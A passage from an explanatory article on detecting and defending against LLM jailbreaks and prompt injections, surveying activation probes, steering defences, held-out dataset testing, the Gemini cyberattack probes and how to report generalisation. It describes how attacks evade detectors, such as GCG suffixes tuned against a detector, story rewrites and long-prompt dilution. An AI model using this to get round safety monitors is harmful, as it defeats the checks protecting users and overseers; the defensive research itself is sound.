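The test jailbreaks used attack styles that were new to the detector, but their topics overlapped with the reference prompts, because all the jailbreaks came from requests in AdvBench, a public collection that also supplied some of those prompts. This overlap probably didn't matter much, since the average score was about 0.88 whether the team drew all its harmful reference prompts from AdvBench or from PKU-SafeRLHF. The low false-alarm rate of 2% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous is less convincing, because those prompts came from OR-Bench, as did 200 of the reference prompts.

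Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of reference prompts. Averaged over three attacks on Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.84 with 200 prompts of each kind to 0.94 with 800, but was 0.91 with 1,200 or 1,600. Several hundred plain harmful requests were enough, and using more than 800 didn't improve the score.

They then gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. The attacker tuned GCG suffixes both to get a harmful answer and to avoid detection. Against four other detectors, this worked 60% of the time on average for Llama 2 7B and 88% for Vicuna 7B, compared with 17% and 13% against the new detector. However, ranks change in jumps, so the attacker couldn't optimise them directly and used smoother substitutes. The defence's designers chose these substitutes, and an outside attacker might find better ones.

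Another approach trains a defence on simulated jailbreak activations, without using any actual jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) starts with the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses. An inner step shifts them in many directions, found without labels, to imitate the activations of successful jailbreaks. An outer step trains a small steering mechanism to move these imitations back towards refusal while leaving harmless prompts alone. Across three models and six well-known families of jailbreak, most attack success rates were below 5%. As training went on, the imitations covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy.

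### Directions from 50 jailbreaks

Models that accept images can also be jailbroken by adding an image, even a blank one, to a harmful request they would otherwise refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, collected 50 such jailbreaks and 50 refused requests from one dataset, HADES. They defined a jailbreak direction $d$ as the direction from the average representation of the refused requests to that of the jailbreaks.

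For each new prompt, they run the model with and without the image and take the difference between the two activations, $\Delta h$. If this difference points clearly along the jailbreak direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.2, they remove that part of it:

$$\hat h = h - (\Delta h \cdot d)\, d$$

This is the same kind of subtraction as in the two-number example, but here the defender does it. Harmless images rarely reach the threshold, so the defence had little effect on ordinary tasks.

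On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) for HADES requests with the most harmful images fell from 85% to 12%. The same direction also lowered ASR from 50% to 22% on a second dataset, RedTeam2K, and from 85% to 15% for an attack that shuffles the text and image. It helped less when the harmful part of the HADES requests appeared only in the image, lowering ASR from 67% to 35%. Wei and colleagues report that ASR also stayed low against an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

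Fifty examples of each kind seem to be enough to find the direction. Ten random samples of this size each gave nearly the same direction as the full dataset. Directions from three datasets and three types of image were also similar. But the method only removes what an image adds, so it does not protect against text-only jailbreaks.

### One signal of harm or several?

These methods would generalise best if every jailbreak used the same internal mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found evidence that jailbreaks don't all use the same one. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether each jailbreak would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, the best probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models and over 80% of the time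 for three.

Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, left out one at a time, and trained probes on the other nine. On the attack left out, the probes often did worse than random guessing, and their average accuracy was typically below 70%. Probes for one model with little safety training did better. The team concludes that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

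This is consistent with the finding that four attacks all lower one signal. A probe learns whatever predicts success in its training data, including features specific to particular attacks, so it can fail on a new attack even if all attacks have something in common. Yu and colleagues tested the shared signal directly by restoring it, but only for four attacks. Some attacks still succeed against ReFAT, which also suggests that the refusal direction doesn't fully explain why attacks succeed.

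In the example with two numbers, a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless. In the images study, Wei and colleagues instead found that successful jailbreaks had activations unlike those of either harmless or refused prompts, and that the answers often included safety warnings. The models apparently recognised the harm but didn't refuse, so a defence that only strengthens recognition might not make them refuse.

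Refusal also overlaps with other behaviours inside the model. Developers sometimes add directions to a model's activations to change those other behaviours. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that such changes can raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. A developer who protects the refusal direction and later steers the model for another purpose could accidentally undo some of the protection.

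### Fewer attacks, but not always fewer harmful requests

Circuit breakers used up to 2,400 harmful examples and ReFAT used 5,000, about as many as the preference pairs in the Egida experiments, but neither method needed any jailbreaks. This matters most for attacks nobody has discovered yet, since developers can write plain harmful requests at any time. Neither paper measured how robustness changes with the number of harmful requests, so a few hundred might have been enough, as they were for the rank-based detector.

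Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training need harmful answers as well as harmful requests. The answers can be dangerous to store and may require a specialist to check. ReFAT and the rank-based detector need only the requests, so they are better suited to topics such as weapons.

All of these defences require access to the model's activations, which the developer has but a business that rents the model over the internet usually doesn't. The attacks that most damaged these defences, freely chosen embeddings and removal of the refusal direction, require the same access, so they mainly threaten models whose weights are public. An attacker who has the weights could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

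## Do detectors recognise attacks, or only the datasets they were trained on?

If a detector's harmful and harmless examples come from different datasets, it can learn to tell the datasets apart by their wording and layout, without learning anything about harm.

Suppose a team has four datasets of 100 prompts each. Its detector flags a prompt as harmful only if it contains a feature found in the harmful training prompts but not in the harmless ones.

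| Dataset | Label | Distinctive feature | Correct, ordinary test | Correct, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | Harmful | Opens with "Imagine" | 100% | 0% |
| E-mails with planted commands | Harmful | Has a line headed "Body" | 100% | 0% |
| Office e-mails | Harmless | Neither | 100% | 100% |
| Homework questions | Harmless | Neither | 100% | 100% |

In an ordinary test, the team sets aside a random fifth of each dataset. Both features appear in the training data, so the detector gets every answer right. If the team instead leaves all the role-play jailbreaks out of training, the detector learns only the "Body" feature and misses them all. Average accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

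*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used leave-one-dataset-out testing to measure how much ordinary tests overstate the performance of real probes. This means training on all the datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model has to process, such as an e-mail. He merged two similar password datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The main probe computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

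A probe gives each prompt a score, and the developer blocks prompts that score above a chosen threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, ignoring ties. The rank-based detector's 94% was an AUC of 0.94, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

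Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, dividing all the prompts into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. As a result, every dataset contributed to both training and testing.

| Model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

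For Llama, the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the attack in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the ordinary test, and in 88 of every 1,000 when whole datasets are held out of training. The official test sets that come with some of the datasets also failed to reveal this problem, giving an AUC of 0.997. Their prompts are new but come from the same sources as the training data.

The results also varied a lot between datasets. Llama's probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, although both consist mainly of undisguised harmful requests. The same probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections delivered through software tools, while the probe for Qwen3.5 2B caught none of them.

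Datasets with a single label account for only part of the gap. In five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower on average when the dataset was held out. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. With both AdvBench and HarmBench missing from training, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Accuracy on the two jailbreak datasets was almost the same whether they were left out together or one at a time.

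### What the probes learn instead

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on just one harmful and one harmless dataset, which makes shortcuts especially easy to learn. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on AdvBench and HarmBench, which they had not seen. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful dataset and Alpaca's general instructions as the harmless one, caught only 15% of AdvBench prompts. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist largely of commands, so the probe may have learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as safe.

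To test this kind of explanation, the team had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, for instance by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased these versions, the probes classified most of them correctly. A simple program that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar datasets, which suggests that classifying those datasets doesn't require much understanding of harm.

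Fomin looked for shortcuts among sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which the LIS team used to choose prompts. He trained a probe on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depends on any one dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If removing one dataset cuts a feature's weight from 10 to 2, and removing any other changes it less, $r_j$ is 0.2. Fomin called a feature a dataset shortcut if $r_j$ was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Llama's figure from 14% to 56%.

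Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Removing Llama's 14 shortcuts barely changed the AUC, because other features provided similar information. The SAE features contain plenty of such information. A separate classifier used them to identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

### Standard remedies

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe so that its internal signals don't reveal which dataset an example came from. The remedies changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between -1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

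The least successful fix came from Fomin, who removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of e-mail attacks but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it harms detection.

A later method, from David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), gives a modest improvement. It adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message, then reads the activations at that point. On datasets held out of training, this raised the AUC by up to about four points on average, depending on the model. The method ranked prompts about as well when the instruction asked for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as when it asked for "malicious" and "benign". The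 instruction seems to make the model's activations more similar across attacks from different datasets, but David and Fomin don't claim that it closes the gap.

A probe with a large gap can still be useful. Fomin's Llama probe caught 56% of jailbreaks from held-out datasets at a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 29% at the same false-positive rate. Llama Guard was much better at detecting plain harmful requests, catching 97% of them compared with 64% for the probe.

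### The Gemini probes

In production, a detector may also face prompts much longer than anything in its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on 3,175 mostly short examples to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. In the long test prompts, which could reach about a million tokens, they placed a harmful request before, after or between whole codebases.

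The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed. The simple probe averages a score over all tokens, while the attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important. The last column gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt and judges it.

| Test | Simple probe | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
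| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The simple probe misses harmful requests in long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose it flags any prompt with an average above zero, and a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +10 each, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at almost −1, so the probe misses it.

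Using the highest score instead of the average fixes the dilution but causes false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens, at least one is likely to score high by chance. One design of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the redesigned probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less.

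This worked without any long training examples. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. In this case, a better design gave most of the benefit of more data. Google's AlphaEvolve system automatically searched about 2,500 designs and found probes that performed about as well as the hand-designed one.

The redesign helped much less with other shifts. The redesigned probe still missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, almost as many as the simple probe. A new way of combining token scores probably can't help much when the disguise changes the scores themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of these attacks but costs far more to run on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. The combination had a lower estimated error than either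 detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

### Why unseen goals can look easy

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gaps for FrameShield, which detects concealed jailbreaks. These are fluent prompts that hide a harmful goal in an innocent framing, such as a film script about a student who cheats in an online exam.

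GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of prompts that vary the framing while keeping the goal fixed, or the reverse. A small network trained on pairs that share a goal or a framing learns to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. FrameShield uses only the framing list. It compares each new prompt with about 1,200 harmless ones and flags it if its framing is more unusual than 95% of theirs.

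To test generalisation, the researchers left some goal categories out of the harmless reference set. With activations from the model's last layer, accuracy averaged over eight models was 73% on familiar categories and 72% on unseen ones. With a version that picks the most informative layer, average accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. The drop was much larger for some models, including Qwen2.5 7B (from 94% to 65%) and Vicuna 13B (from 81% to 59%).

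Fomin's test removes a dataset's topics, wording, layout and often its type of attack at once, whereas Farzam and colleagues changed only the goals. The same model wrote both the seen and unseen prompts from the same instructions, with similar fictional framings, and FrameShield is designed to ignore the goal. Their results therefore suggest that the detector copes fairly well with new topics, but not necessarily with a new style of disguise or prompts from another source. Its average accuracy was also low, at 72 or 73% for seen and unseen goals, so it had less room to fall when the goals changed.

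### High AUC, few attacks caught

A detector can have a good AUC on unfamiliar attacks and still catch very few of them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) retested the rank-based detector from the manifold trajectory study. This detector compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Its average AUC across 12 kinds of jailbreak was between 0.91 and 0.96 on four models, close to the original result.

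The team then used a curated set of instructions to set a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. The detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Real users write in messier ways, so a detector that has learned what tidy prompts look like is more likely to flag theirs.

When the researchers set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the detector caught 55 to 74% of attacks on average. At a stricter target of 1% false alarms, it caught 13 to 37%. None of the four activation-based detectors they tested averaged more than 41.6% at that target on any model.

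On Llama 3, the rank-based detector had an AUC of 0.918 for one style of attack, but caught only 0.2% of those attacks when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. This is possible because AUC measures performance across all thresholds, including impractical ones. If every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 8%, the AUC is 0.92, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks.

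On Llama 3, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts built like the missed attack raised detection of that attack from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change didn't help with the targeted attack and cut detection of the others from 47% to under 10%. A developer who patches a detector with new examples therefore has to retest it on the old attacks.

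### From an unseen test to an attacker who searches

All of these tests use attacks prepared in advance. A model wrote each of the story attacks against the Gemini probes without feedback from the probe, although Kramár and colleagues call these attacks "adaptive".

Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by using attacks that adapted to the defence. They concluded that fixed tests make defences look more robust than they are. Kramár and colleagues cite this work when they acknowledge that their own improvements do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

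A perfect score on a fixed test wouldn't be enough either, even against an attacker who learns nothing from failure. Suppose a team tries $N$ independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack really has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^N$. The test can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any $p$ for which this chance is at least 5%. At the limit,

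$$(1-p)^N = 0.05$$

If all 1,000 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A held-out test estimates how often a defence fails on attacks written without knowledge of it. A real attacker can use each refusal to choose the next attempt, can look for kinds of prompt the test never sampled, and needs only one that works. The held-out test is still useful because many people who misuse a model will copy a published jailbreak and never search for a new one. Fomin describes held-out testing and searching for failures as complementary.

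### What a claim of generalisation has to report

Anyone claiming that a detector generalises to unseen attacks needs to specify what was held out of training. FrameShield's 72% and Fomin's results both concern unseen prompts, but only Fomin held out entire sources. Fomin also warns that if several datasets were built in the same way, holding out one of them understates the gap a developer will see in deployment.

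The report also has to describe **overlap with the training data**, including copies of a request in a new disguise. Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long test attacks (80%) because they contained requests that also appeared in the short training prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of his prompts had exact copies in other datasets, all of them harmless. *Gate AI* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector, runs a parallel test that keeps each group of near-duplicates, or of prompts derived from the same original, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

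The **false-alarm rate** must be measured on harmless prompts like those the detector will receive in use, with a single threshold for every test. In Fomin's experiments the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so tuning it for each one would rely on information that isn't available in deployment. *Gate AI* uses one threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks, set to keep false alarms at or below 1%. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 are attacks, even a 1% rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. The rank-based detector, which caught 12.5% of attacks on Llama 2 at that rate, would catch 12 or 13 of the 100.

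To interpret an adaptive test, readers need to know how many attempts or hours the attackers had, what they knew about the defence, and whether they could see its scores or only its refusals. Without these details, "no successful attack" means little. Anthropic's reports on its classifiers give hours and numbers of queries, so readers can compare one version with the next.

Finally, the report needs to give **uncertainty across attack styles**, which is usually much larger than uncertainty across prompts. The rank-based detector caught 57% of attacks on Llama 2 at the 5% setting, averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak and about 3,270 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points. But detection ranged from 3% for requests translated into Zulu to 96% for jailbreaks collected from real users. If the aim is to predict performance on a new kind of attack,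 the sample size is 12, and the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} = \frac{0.31}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.09$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between kinds of attack and $m$ is their number. The 95% margin is then about 20 points, so the average for new kinds of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Writing another 500 prompts in each style would hardly narrow this range. Even 20 points is optimistic, because three of the 12 kinds are versions of the same persuasion attack, and attackers don't choose their next style at random.
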